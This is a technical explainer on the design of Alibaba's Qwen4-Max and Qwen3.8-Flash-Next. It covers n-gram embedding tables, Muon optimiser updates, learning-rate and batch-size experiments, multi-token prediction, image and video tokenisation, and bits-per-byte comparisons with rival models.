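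If the facts really were separate, engineers could update a model by retraining only the table. Kellogg describes a study that tried this on a related model. Retraining the table preserved more of the model's mathematics and coding ability than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, but the model learned less of the new material. The model also looks up different rows for different wordings of a fact, so an edit made with one phrasing may not carry over to another.

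### Engram and Google's per-layer embeddings

DeepSeek designed Engram to save the computation that a mixture of experts uses to recognise fixed phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram and treats its lookup table as an alternative to experts. For the test model Engram-27B, DeepSeek cut the routed experts from 72 to 55 and put the freed parameters into a 5.7-billion-parameter table, 21% of the model's total. That is close to the share at which Qwen measured its lowest loss.

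DeepSeek has since used the method on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion table parameters, split equally between layers 2 and 15, that also looks up four-token sequences. DeepSeek dropped the convolution because the gain didn't justify making the model more complex to run. It kept a step that gives variants of a word, such as "City" and "city", the same ID before hashing, which reduces the number of token IDs from about 129,000 to 99,000. The Qwen team also tried merging IDs but saw no consistent benefit and left it out, so Flash-Next looks up "New York" and "new york" in different rows.

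Google uses per-layer embeddings for a different purpose, to fit a model onto a phone. In Gemma 3n, from 2025, every layer has its own extra vector for each token, which it looks up using only the current token. A device can keep these vectors outside its accelerator's memory, so the larger version, with about 8 billion parameters, needs accelerator memory for only about 4 billion.

Qwen's table combines Google's way of saving memory with Engram's use of preceding tokens, so people have mixed up the names. Chen and colleagues call Flash-Next's table a per-layer embedding although only one layer has it, and Unsloth calls the one in Qwen4-35B-A3B an engram.

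## Training, stability and multi-token prediction

In pre-training, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text to lower the loss. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max completed this stage without any loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. Small spikes fade by themselves, but after a large one the engineers may have to restart from a saved copy of the model and repeat the training done since it was saved.

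Alibaba mainly credits improvements in the architecture and in training optimisation for Qwen4-Max's smooth training run. It made a similar claim about Qwen3-Max in 2025, according to The Decoder. That model had over a trillion parameters and no Gated Residual, so Qwen4-Max's smooth run is only weak evidence that it needed the new parts to stay stable.

### What the loss curve shows

The published loss curve falls from about 1.8 to about 1.04, which means the geometric mean probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a 250,000-token vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4, so the curve evidently leaves out the first training steps.

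The curve can't tell us how much computation the training took. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. For Qwen4-Max, this comes to 6 × 71 billion = 426 billion operations per token. Training on 10 trillion tokens would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and training on 40 trillion would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$. Because the curve's horizontal axis shows only the percentage completed, either would fit.

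We also can't work out from the dates how much computation the training used. Alibaba said on 22 September 2026 that Qwen4 was in training, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), and it opened the preview of Qwen4-Max 50 days later. We would need to know when training began, how many chips Alibaba used and how fast they ran.

We also can't work backwards from the final loss, because it depends on the training text. Code, for example, is usually easier to predict than prose, so a model trained on more code can have a lower loss without being better.

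Alibaba has confirmed that Qwen4-Max trained without spikes, uses the Gated Residual and has a multi-token prediction (MTP) module. The optimiser settings, stress tests and acceptance figures below come from Flash-Next or smaller test models.

### How Muon updates a matrix

Flash-Next uses the Muon optimiser for most of its weights. PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a Korean forum article, lists Muon as one of the model's four main changes, along with changes to attention, the residual stream and the embedding. Deutscher's launch report on Qwen4-Max describes the other three but doesn't name an optimiser. Qwen4-Max probably uses Muon too, since Flash-Next was a preview of its generation.

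The usual optimiser for language models, AdamW, treats every parameter separately. It keeps a running average $m$ of the parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, then changes the parameter by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large gradients have a large $v$, so all parameters move by roughly similar amounts. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly at every step.

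Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once, in three steps. It first adds the new gradient $G_t$ to a decaying sum of earlier ones, called momentum:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad \tilde M_t = G_t + \mu M_t$$

The Qwen team sets $\mu$ to 0.95. Momentum reinforces changes that many batches agree on and lets random differences between batches partly cancel out.

In the second step, Muon orthogonalises the momentum matrix $\tilde M$. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input and has a strength called a singular value. The decomposition $\tilde M = U \Sigma V^\top$ puts the singular values in $\Sigma$. Muon replaces them all with 1, which leaves $O = U V^\top$.

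Finding the singular values exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides $\tilde M$ by its overall size, so that no singular value is above 1, and then repeats

$$X_{k+1} = a_k X_k + b_k X_k X_k^\top X_k + c_k (X_k X_k^\top)^2 X_k$$

Each round turns every singular value $s$ into $a_k s + b_k s^3 + c_k s^5$. In the simplest version, $a = 1.5$, $b = -0.5$ and $c = 0$. A singular value of 0.1 then grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998 over eight rounds, while a value of 1 stays at 1. Flash-Next uses the published Polar Express coefficients, which change each round to bring the singular values as close as possible to 1 in a given number of rounds.

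The last step is the update itself. For a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, it is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \cdot 0.2\sqrt{\max(A, B)}\; O_t$$

The square root cancels out the effect of the matrix's shape, so a typical entry changes by about $0.2\,\eta$ in any matrix.

A small example shows how the two optimisers differ. Suppose the gradient of a two-by-two matrix stays at

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

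This matrix combines two patterns. The stronger one, with a singular value of 5, responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the weaker one, with a singular value of 1, responds to their difference. Before multiplying by the learning rate, AdamW and Muon turn the gradient into

$$\text{AdamW: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Muon: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}$$

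AdamW's update responds only to the sum of the inputs, so it loses the weaker pattern completely. Muon's update corrects both patterns equally.

*From Muon to Gradient Clipping* (Sun, 2025) derives this rule from the fact that a small update $\Delta W$ changes the loss by approximately $\text{Tr}(G^\top \Delta W)$. Among all updates that stretch no input by more than a fixed factor, the one that lowers the loss fastest is a multiple of $-UV^\top$.

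Muon can make training extremely unstable when applied directly to the matrices that produce queries and keys, as Sun notes. 苏 (2025), in *QK-Clip*, reports that Muon worked on a model with 16 billion parameters, but that the products of queries and keys exploded in models with more than 100 billion. When these products become huge, the softmax puts almost all the weight on a single token. The remedy was QK-Clip, which limits the products. Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters but trained without QK-Clip.

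### Which weights use Muon

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* assigns the optimisers as follows:

| Optimiser | Weights in Flash-Next |
|---|---|
| Muon | Query, key, value and output matrices in attention; the main input and output matrices in GDN; all experts; the key and value matrices of the n-gram layer |
| AdamW | Token embeddings, output head, router, the gate matrices of the Gated Residual, the output gates of attention and GDN |
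| Adam, without weight decay | The n-gram table |

The experts hold 97% of the backbone's parameters, so Muon trains nearly all of it.

The Qwen team also tried Muon on the router, but it made the router unstable early in training. Using Muon only later was safe but brought no significant gain. A possible reason is that each row of the router scores one expert, so the rows share little structure that orthogonalisation can use. The gate matrices of the Gated Residual also did better with AdamW, which the team attributes to their very elongated shape of 320 by 10,240.

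The team doesn't explain why it turned off weight decay for the n-gram table. Most rows go unused in any one step, so weight decay would probably keep shrinking the rows for rare phrases between their infrequent gradient updates.

Training software often stores several matrices as one, such as the query, key and value matrices of all heads, to make multiplication faster. Orthogonalising this fused matrix would make the update of each part depend on the others. For example, if two matrices hold one number each and have momenta of 12 and 5, both momenta become 1 when orthogonalised separately, but 0.92 and 0.38 when stacked into one matrix first.

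Fusing matrices also distorts the scaling factor, which depends on matrix shape. In Flash-Next, a single query head has a 256 by 2,560 matrix, while the fused matrix has at least 7,168 rows, so the factor would be about 1.7 times as large. The Qwen team therefore splits the fused matrices before orthogonalising them, then recombines the results.

Splitting attention and GDN matrices by head improved both the loss and benchmark scores. Splitting each expert's two input matrices hardly changed the loss but slightly improved benchmark scores. The smaller effect makes sense because the longer side of an expert's matrix is 2,560 with or without the split, so the scaling factor stays the same.

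The team chose eight rounds of Newton–Schulz because the more accurate result made jumps in the gradient smaller and rarer in stress tests. Running $K$ rounds takes about $4K \max(A,B)\min(A,B)^2$ operations, so eight rounds take 20,480 per parameter for an expert's 640-by-2,560 matrix. With a batch of 8.4 million tokens, each expert processes about 164,000 of them on average, which takes about 980,000 operations per parameter. Muon would therefore add about 2% to that computation.

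The Qwen team assigns whole matrices to chips according to the estimated computation each matrix requires. This depends on the matrix's shape, so giving each chip the same number of parameters would leave some chips waiting for others.

### Larger batches and a higher learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the batch size sets how many tokens the model processes before each update. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient but means fewer updates for the same amount of text.

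Training with Flash-Next's architecture and Muon was so stable under Qwen3.5's settings that the Qwen team suspected more aggressive settings would work. The team therefore refitted its scaling law for batch size and learning rate. The new law predicts much larger values for both, and a learning rate that falls more slowly as models grow. The team published predictions for two test models, but not the formula.

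The first test model had 10.8 billion parameters, 0.89 billion of them active, and trained on 4 trillion tokens. With the old batch size of 12.6 million tokens, the final loss was 1.5774. The predicted batch size of 25.2 million gave 1.5702, and 37.7 million gave 1.5707. A batch that is too small therefore raises the loss more than one that is somewhat too large.

The second was much larger, with 156 billion parameters and 7 billion active, but trained on only 419 billion tokens:

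| Setting | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2 million | 0.00068 | 56.41 |
| Predicted optimum | 8.4 million | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
| Lower learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Higher learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Larger batch | 10.5 million | 0.00201 | 60.06 |

The old recipe's loss was only 0.0078 above that of the predicted optimum, but its average score was four points lower. The losses of the other four settings were within 0.0007 of each other, which is close to the noise between runs, so the formula's prediction only has to be roughly right. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of batch size and learning rate, because the new recipe changes both.

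Many large training runs start with small batches and increase them gradually, because early in training even a small batch is enough to determine which way to adjust the weights, and a large one seems wasteful. The Qwen team tested this on the smaller model by raising the batch size in equal steps from 6.3 million to 25.2 million tokens over the first 524 billion tokens of training.

This batch-size warmup took 18.8% more update steps over the whole run than a constant batch of 25.2 million tokens would have. The constant batch would need about 20,800 steps for the first 524 billion tokens, while the three smaller batch sizes would need about 50,800 if each covered a third of that text. The extra 30,000 steps are almost a fifth of the 159,000 that the whole run would take with a constant batch.

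The additional steps from batch-size warmup didn't help. The model with warmup sometimes had a slightly lower loss just after reaching the full batch size, but by the end its loss was 0.00025 higher than that of the model without it. A second version, with a lower peak learning rate to suit the smaller batches, ended with a loss 0.00035 higher. Both gaps are within the variation between runs. The Qwen team dropped warmup because it took longer and had no benefit.

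We can't infer Qwen4-Max's batch size from any of this. The two test models differ by a factor of three, and the best value depends on the model's size and the number of training tokens, which is undisclosed.

### Stress tests at up to four times the best learning rate

Earlier research found that a small model trained with too high a learning rate shows instabilities similar to those of much larger models. The Qwen team used this finding to compare recipes on a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They held the learning rate constant at two or four times the best value, rather than lowering it over time as is usual.

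The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than 0.1 above its median over 201 steps. It also counted how often the gradient's overall size passed 0.5, above which the software scales the gradient down.

| Recipe | Spikes per 10,000 steps, at twice the best rate | Spikes per 10,000 steps, at four times | Steps over the gradient threshold, at four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 design with AdamW | 4.3 | 183 | 213 of 19,932 |
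| Qwen3.5 design with Muon | 0.2 | Not reported | 0 |
| Muon and Gated Residual | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the optimiser, since Muon alone kept the gradient below the threshold at four times the optimal learning rate. The paper gives learning rates only as multiples of the optimum, so it isn't clear whether the AdamW and Muon runs used the same rates.

A separate experiment isolated the effect of the gate in the Gated Residual, which rescales each block's input. The team trained the model with and without GatedNorm, keeping everything else the same and using AdamW at three times the best learning rate. The gate reduced spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps and crossings of the gradient threshold from 256 to 20.

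In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team suggests that a model without the gate uses outliers for rescaling, that these outliers make it fragile at high learning rates, and that the gate takes over the rescaling. At three times the best learning rate, the gated model had smaller outliers than the ungated model had at the normal rate.

Outliers can't be the whole explanation, though. At twice the best learning rate, the Muon runs had larger maximum values than the AdamW run but far fewer spikes. The gate experiment used AdamW, so it doesn't measure how much the gate adds when Muon has already made training more stable.

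In a comparison at production scale, the team trained three models on the same first 276 billion tokens, all with Muon and Flash-Next's actual learning rate. The median gradient size was 0.097 for the Qwen3.5 design, 0.053 with the Gated Residual added, and 0.043 for the complete Flash-Next. Only the model without the Gated Residual crossed the clipping threshold. The complete design also had the lowest loss, 0.032 below the version with just the Gated Residual.

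### What the tests can predict about a larger run

The stress test predicted that the new recipe would be at least as stable as the old one. The prediction held for Flash-Next, which has five times as many parameters as the test model and trained without a spike. Qwen4-Max may be a second successful case, at 96 times the total parameters and 24 times the active ones, but only if it used the same recipe.

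Training at a high learning rate simulates one danger of long runs, the many steps they spend near the peak learning rate. Comparing two recipes this way can show which is more stable under that condition, but not how likely a larger run is to fail. The test may also miss problems that appear only in wider or deeper layers, or after tens of trillions of tokens. Faulty chips and bad batches of data can cause problems at any learning rate.

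The old recipe did badly in the test at four times the best learning rate, but Alibaba had already used it successfully in large models. A recipe that fails at that rate can therefore still work at the normal one. The extra margin may matter more for later models such as Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, which IT168 reports Alibaba plans to expand to 5–10 trillion parameters.

### How multi-token prediction speeds up writing

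The multi-token prediction (MTP) module guesses several tokens, which the main model can check in one forward pass. This is much faster than generating them in separate passes because most decoding time is spent moving data.

The Qwen team's paper doesn't describe how it trains this module. In the usual design, the module receives the main model's final hidden state for token $t$, along with the embedding of token $t+1$, and learns to predict token $t+2$. Training adds its error to the ordinary loss with a small weight $\lambda$:

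$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{MTP}}$$

During text generation, the module can predict several tokens in a row by using each prediction as its next input. In Flash-Next, the module has a single layer and doesn't use the n-gram table, according to LMSYS.

The main model then checks the guesses, in a method called speculative decoding. For example, the text so far might be "The capital of France is", and the module might guess "Paris", "which", "lies" and "beside". The main model processes all four guesses in one run and computes its own prediction at each position. If its predictions match the first three guesses but the fourth is "on" instead of "beside", the program keeps the three matching guesses and adds "on", so one run of the main model produces four tokens.

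The check can also work when models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as they often do. If the module gave its guess a probability of $q$ and the main model gives the same token $p$, the program keeps the guess with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the main model considers more probable than the module did, in proportion to the difference. The output has exactly the same probabilities as in ordinary generation, so a bad module slows generation but doesn't make the answers worse.

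In Flash-Next, the module also uses QSA, so on long texts it would spend much of its time searching for relevant blocks. LMSYS's software avoids most of this searching by running the indexer only once after each check, when the module processes the newly accepted tokens. The module then reuses the selected blocks for all of its next guesses, adding only the tokens it has guessed since. With four guessing steps, the indexer runs once instead of four times.

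This works because the module predicts only a few tokens ahead, and the relevant parts of a long text rarely change that quickly. The main model still makes its own selection when it checks the guesses, so an outdated selection in the module can only cause more rejected guesses.

The Qwen team measured how many tokens each check produced when the module made four guesses:

| Test | Full attention | QSA with reused blocks |
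|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.44 | 3.47 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.19 | 4.20 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.29 | 4.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.24 | 4.26 |
| MBPP (programming) | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Average | 4.06 | 4.07 |

Several of these averages are above four, so they must include the token that the main model adds itself, which makes the maximum five. If every guess has the same chance $a$ of being right, the expected number is

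$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4$$

An average of 4.07 then corresponds to a 90% chance for each guess. That chance is about 92% for MATH and 82% for MT-Bench, probably because a conversation can reasonably continue in more ways than a calculation can.

Producing four tokens per run makes the model less than four times as fast, because guessing takes time and checking five tokens takes longer than producing one. LMSYS measured 540 tokens per second for a single conversation on four NVIDIA B200 chips, with 3.3 tokens per check, or about 6 milliseconds per round of guessing and checking. LMSYS doesn't give a speed without multi-token prediction, but if a round takes 1.3 times as long as an ordinary run, the speedup would be 3.3 / 1.3 ≈ 2.5.

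The mixture of experts reduces the gain for a single conversation because five tokens may each need different experts. If each token's experts are selected independently, Flash-Next has to read about 48 routed experts per layer instead of 10, or roughly 15 billion parameters in total instead of 6 billion. Spread over 4.07 tokens, that is 3.7 billion parameters per token, a saving of only about 40%. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would make the saving larger.

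When the chips serve 128 conversations at once, they read nearly all the experts anyway, so checking extra guessed tokens adds little data movement. In very large batches, computation becomes the bottleneck, and every rejected guess wastes some of it. The best number of guesses for Qwen4-Max therefore depends on how many users share its chips and on its undisclosed expert layout and acceptance rates.

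## Text, image and video input

Qwen4-Max takes text, images and video as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph or write code that draws a chart, but it doesn't generate pictures directly. Alibaba doesn't list sound as an input, so the model presumably receives video as silent frames.

The small open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, also has native text, image and video inputs, according to the launch article quoted in らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026), a Japanese news report. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the same inputs for the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, whose downloadable version handled only text.

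### What "native" means

Developers commonly build models that can process images in one of two ways. One is to finish a text model, then attach a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into lists of numbers, and train the combination on images with text. The other is to mix images, video and text during the main pre-training, so that the language model learns its weights from all three. Developers usually call the second kind of model native.

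Qwen has used two approaches to multimodal training. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model built on Qwen3, an existing text model. Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 reports "early fusion training on multimodal tokens", which means mixing text, images and video from an early stage. NVIDIA's page on the largest Qwen3.5 model puts this training data at trillions of tokens.

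A natively multimodal model can still have a separate vision encoder. The Qwen3.5 model card describes a language model with a vision encoder, and users who need only text can skip loading the encoder to leave more memory for the KV cache. Alibaba could therefore have released a text-only Qwen3.8-Max by leaving out the encoder, although it may have had to change other things too.

There is less evidence for calling Qwen4-Max "native", because 凤凰网 reports that the model has native vision but doesn't describe how Alibaba trained it. The Qwen3.5 generation already used mixed training, so Qwen4-Max very probably does too. How much of its training data is images and video, and when they were added during training, would matter more than whether the model is called native.

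### From pixels to tokens

The Qwen3-VL report describes the image pipeline in the most detail. Qwen4-Max may use different settings, but the steps are probably similar. Flash-Next has the same vision encoder as Qwen3.8-27B, even though most of its language model is different.

The software first resizes the image slightly so that it divides evenly, then cuts it into square patches. In Qwen3-VL's released settings, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers in total. A learned matrix converts these numbers into the patch's first hidden state.

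The vision encoder then processes all the patches together. It is a transformer, but unlike the language model, it lets each patch attend to those after it as well as those before it. Qwen3-VL's encoder started as SigLIP-2, which Google had trained to match images with their captions, and was then trained further on images of varying sizes. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how vision models count objects, reports that the encoder in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has about 400 million parameters. For Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models, the documentation page *Qwen3.5 Moe* gives a default of 27 encoder layers with 1,152 numbers per patch. An encoder of that size would add less than 0.02% to the parameter count of Qwen4-Max's backbone.

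Next, a small network called the merger combines each two-by-two square of patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. It converts the patches' four lists of 1,152 numbers, 4,608 in total, into a single list as long as the language model's hidden state. In a model as wide as Flash-Next, that would be 2,560 numbers.

Finally, the software inserts the visual tokens into the text. A placeholder token marks each image's position in the prompt, and *Qwen3-VL*, another documentation page, lists a separate placeholder for video. The software expands each placeholder into one copy per visual token and replaces the copies' embeddings with the merger's output. The language model's layers then process text and visual tokens in one sequence.

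Qwen3-VL also uses a method called DeepStack, which feeds features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder directly into several of the language model's layers. These features may retain details that the encoder's final layer has lost. The original DeepStack also used close-up crops of the image, which for a square photograph had four times as many tokens as the main view. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Qwen's version instead reuses the same grid of tokens, so it adds neither tokens nor resolution. It is unclear whether Qwen4 uses DeepStack.

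### How many tokens an image takes

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. After merging, this leaves

$$\frac{1{,}024}{16 \times 2} \times \frac{1{,}024}{16 \times 2} = 32 \times 32 = 1{,}024 \text{ tokens}$$

plus two markers for the start and end of the image. Doubling both sides gives four times as many tokens. In Flash-Next's KV cache, these 1,024 tokens would take up about 25 megabytes, the same as 1,024 tokens of text.

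A scanned A4 page at 150 dots per inch is about 1,248 by 1,760 pixels, or 2,145 tokens. About 466 such pages would fit in a million-token context. The same pages would usually take far fewer tokens as plain text, but the scan preserves the layout, diagrams and handwriting. Shrinking the scan saves tokens, but each token then covers more of the page, and small print may become unreadable.

### Video frames and timestamps

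Video input also requires choosing how many frames to sample. The Qwen3.5 model card gives a default of two frames per second, which users can change. Anything that happens entirely between two sampled frames is missing from the model's input.

Qwen3-VL's encoder combines two consecutive frames before processing them, so at the default rate of two frames per second, each second of video produces one grid of visual tokens. The software inserts the time before each grid as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds" in angle brackets. The model can then find what happened at a given time, or report when an event happened, by reading and writing numbers as text.

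With frames of 1,024 by 576 pixels, one second takes 32 × 18 = 576 visual tokens. If the timestamp and markers take another ten, a million tokens hold 1,706 seconds, or about 28 minutes:

| Frame size in pixels | Visual tokens per second | Video in a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 512 × 288 | 144 | 108 minutes |
| 1,024 × 576 | 576 | 28 minutes |
| 1,920 × 1,088 | 2,040 | 8 minutes |

At one frame per second, each of these would be twice as long. But the window must also hold the model's reasoning and answer. Reserving the output allowance Qwen recommends for demanding agent tasks in Flash-Next would leave room for only about 17 minutes of the medium-sized video.

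Qwen3-VL's test of finding one frame in a million tokens used a video about two hours long, or roughly 139 tokens per second, so the frames must have been small or widely spaced. A model can recognise a distinctive frame at that level of detail, but it might not be able to read the text on a slide in the same video.

### Positions in time, height and width

Qwen's vision models use multimodal RoPE (MRoPE), which gives each token three positions: $t$ for time, $h$ for height and $w$ for width. This makes vertical neighbours in an image as close as horizontal ones. If the models numbered visual tokens row by row, like words, vertical neighbours in a 1,024-pixel-wide image would be 32 positions apart and horizontal neighbours one apart.

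*Qwen-3D* (2026), a paper on understanding three-dimensional scenes, describes how Qwen2.5-VL numbers token positions. For text, all three positions are the same and increase by one with each token, so MRoPE works exactly like ordinary RoPE. Each new stretch of text or images starts after the highest position used so far.

Suppose five text tokens, at positions 0 to 4, come before a 32 by 32 grid of visual tokens. Every token in the grid has $t = 5$, while $h$ and $w$ run from 5 to 36. The token in the fourth row and eleventh column has the position $(t, h, w) = (5, 8, 15)$. The text after the image continues at position 37, although 1,029 tokens precede it.

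The attention layer rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, as in ordinary RoPE, but each pair's rotation angle depends on only one of the three positions. The Qwen3.5 card lists 11 of the 32 pairs for time, 11 for height and 10 for width.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds, so it matters which ones encode time, height and width. If time had the first 11, which are the fastest, even the slowest of them would complete a turn in about 970 positions, making long intervals hard to distinguish. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 therefore interleave the three dimensions across the pairs. All three then have both fast and slow pairs, and the slowest time pair takes 23 million positions to complete a turn.

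This numbering also makes positions grow more slowly than the token count. If Qwen4 combines it with text timestamps, each second of the medium-sized video would advance the position by 32 for the grid and about ten for the text. A million tokens of that video would then reach only position 72,000, within the 262,144 positions of Flash-Next's native window. Long videos would therefore be much less likely than long texts to produce rotation angles outside the training range. But the GDN layers would still have to compress a million tokens, and QSA would have to search them.

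### Visual tokens in the GDN, QSA and n-gram layers

GDN layers process an image row by row, so they reach the upper part of an object before the lower part. This seems to do little harm, possibly because the encoder has already combined information from the whole image. Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 GDN layers and eight full-attention layers, does well on the image and video tests in its model card.

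That card doesn't test block selection, because Qwen3.5 predates QSA. If Flash-Next groups visual tokens the way it groups text, four neighbours from one row form a block, which covers a strip of 128 by 32 pixels. When a row doesn't end at a block boundary, a block can also join the right edge of that row to the left edge of the next. Averaging the block's keys would then mix two unrelated parts of the image.

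Selection hardly matters for a single image. Flash-Next's budget of 2,048 tokens covers a 1,024 by 1,024 image and another thousand tokens of text, so each QSA layer can attend to the entire prompt. In a million-token video, the budget equals about three and a half seconds of medium-sized frames, although the 512 selected blocks can come from anywhere in the video. The Qwen team compared QSA with full attention at long lengths on RULER and MRCR, which contain only text and so don't measure how well the indexer finds a detail in a frame.

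The n-gram table raises a different problem because it finds its rows from token IDs. In Qwen3-VL, all the visual tokens in an image share one placeholder ID. If Qwen4 does the same, a lookup in the middle of any image would always find the same rows, whatever the image showed. The table could help with the text around an image, or with words the model writes about it, but not with recognising what is in it. Qwen could either skip the lookup at these positions or train the layer's gate to ignore the result.

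### Image and video scores

Launch coverage of Qwen4-Max focuses on professional work and software. 凤凰网's report describes the model's vision as native but gives no image or video scores for it or its rivals. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) concludes from the published evaluations that Qwen4-35B-A3B does unusually well for its size in multimodal understanding, among other areas.

Figures for earlier Qwen models give a rough idea of what to expect. Those for Qwen3.8-Max come from a summary of Alibaba's results by Tabbit, and the rest from Qwen's Qwen3.5-4B card:

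| Test | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 63.0 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 82.3 |
| MathVision | 65.7 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 95.2 / 97.7 |
| SimpleVQA | 54.3 | 43.4 | 51.2 | – |
| VideoMME, with subtitles | 79.9 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 90.4 |
| VideoMME, without subtitles | 73.3 | 76.9 | 78.4 | – |
| LVBench | 59.2 | 66.4 | 70.0 | – |

MMMU-Pro consists of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images, with up to ten answer choices each. In one version, the model has to read the question from the image. MathVision uses competition problems with figures. Tabbit gives two MathVision scores for Qwen3.8-Max without explaining why they differ. The model may have been able to run code for only one of them.

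SimpleVQA has short factual questions about pictures, so it tests both visual recognition and factual knowledge. VideoMME has multiple-choice questions about videos that last from a few seconds to an hour, and guessing would score 25%. LVBench uses only long videos.

Qwen3.5-4B beats Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on every test in the table except SimpleVQA, with less than a seventh of the total parameters. This is the best published sign that native training helps, but the newer model also has a different architecture and newer training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. Its much lower SimpleVQA score makes sense if a small model can recognise objects well but has less room to store facts about them. Qwen4-Max has plenty of room for facts, so it probably doesn't share this weakness.

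Subtitles raise the VideoMME scores of all three smaller Qwen models by six to seven points. Qwen3.8-Max's score of 90.4 therefore partly measures how well it reads subtitles, and with a similar gap it would score about 84 from the frames alone. If Qwen4-Max can't process audio, a transcript of a recorded lecture or meeting may help it more than a higher frame rate, and an hour of speech takes only around 12,000 tokens.

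## Measured quality, token use and price

A base model is a language model that has finished pre-training but hasn't yet been trained in reasoning, tool use or conversation. The effects of an architecture are easiest to see at this stage, before further training changes the model. Alibaba has compared the base version of Qwen4-Max with four others in bits per byte, the same measure as in the Olmo Hybrid tests.

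### Bits per byte

The loss per token isn't comparable between models with different vocabularies, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte (BPB) divides the total loss on a text by the text's size in bytes instead. For a loss of $L$ per token and an average of $b$ bytes per token, it is

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2}$$

where dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss into bits. A model with four-byte tokens and a loss of 1.2 has a BPB of 0.43, and so does a model with five-byte tokens and a loss of 1.5.

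*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Park's article on the launch, reports Alibaba's results as bits per byte (BPB) multiplied by ten, where lower is better. On knowledge texts, Qwen4-Max-Base scored 4.86, 13.2% lower than Qwen3.8-Max-Base's 5.60. For a four-byte token, this raises the typical probability assigned to the correct token from about 21% to 26%.

Alibaba also tested code, question answering, and science and mathematics. Across the four areas, BPB fell by about 5–13%, although the new model uses a quarter fewer active parameters. Qwen4-Max-Base had the lowest BPB in every area, ahead of its predecessor, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

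The comparison with other companies' models is less certain than the one with Qwen3.8-Max. Only DeepSeek's model has "Base" in its name, so the versions of GLM and Kimi may have already gone through post-training. That alone could have raised their BPB, because post-training moves a model away from predicting ordinary text. Alibaba also chose the test texts, and a model trained on more text of the same kind will predict them better.

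A lower loss doesn't raise benchmark scores at a fixed rate. In the ablations from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, adding residual branches with fixed weights raised the average score by about 0.75 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. The new batch size and learning rate raised it by about 5.3 points per 0.01, though on a larger model and a slightly different set of benchmarks. Enlarging an already big n-gram table lowered the loss but didn't raise most scores.

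Those ablations changed the loss by only about 1%. A cut of 5–13% is large enough that Qwen4-Max-Base is very probably better than its predecessor, but we can't use it to estimate the gain in coding or legal work.

### Flash-Next against a larger predecessor

Flash-Next provides a comparison on actual tasks. The Qwen team tested its base version against that of Qwen3.7-Plus, the team's earlier 397-billion-parameter model:

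| Benchmark | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Redux | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 |
| SuperGPQA | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 |
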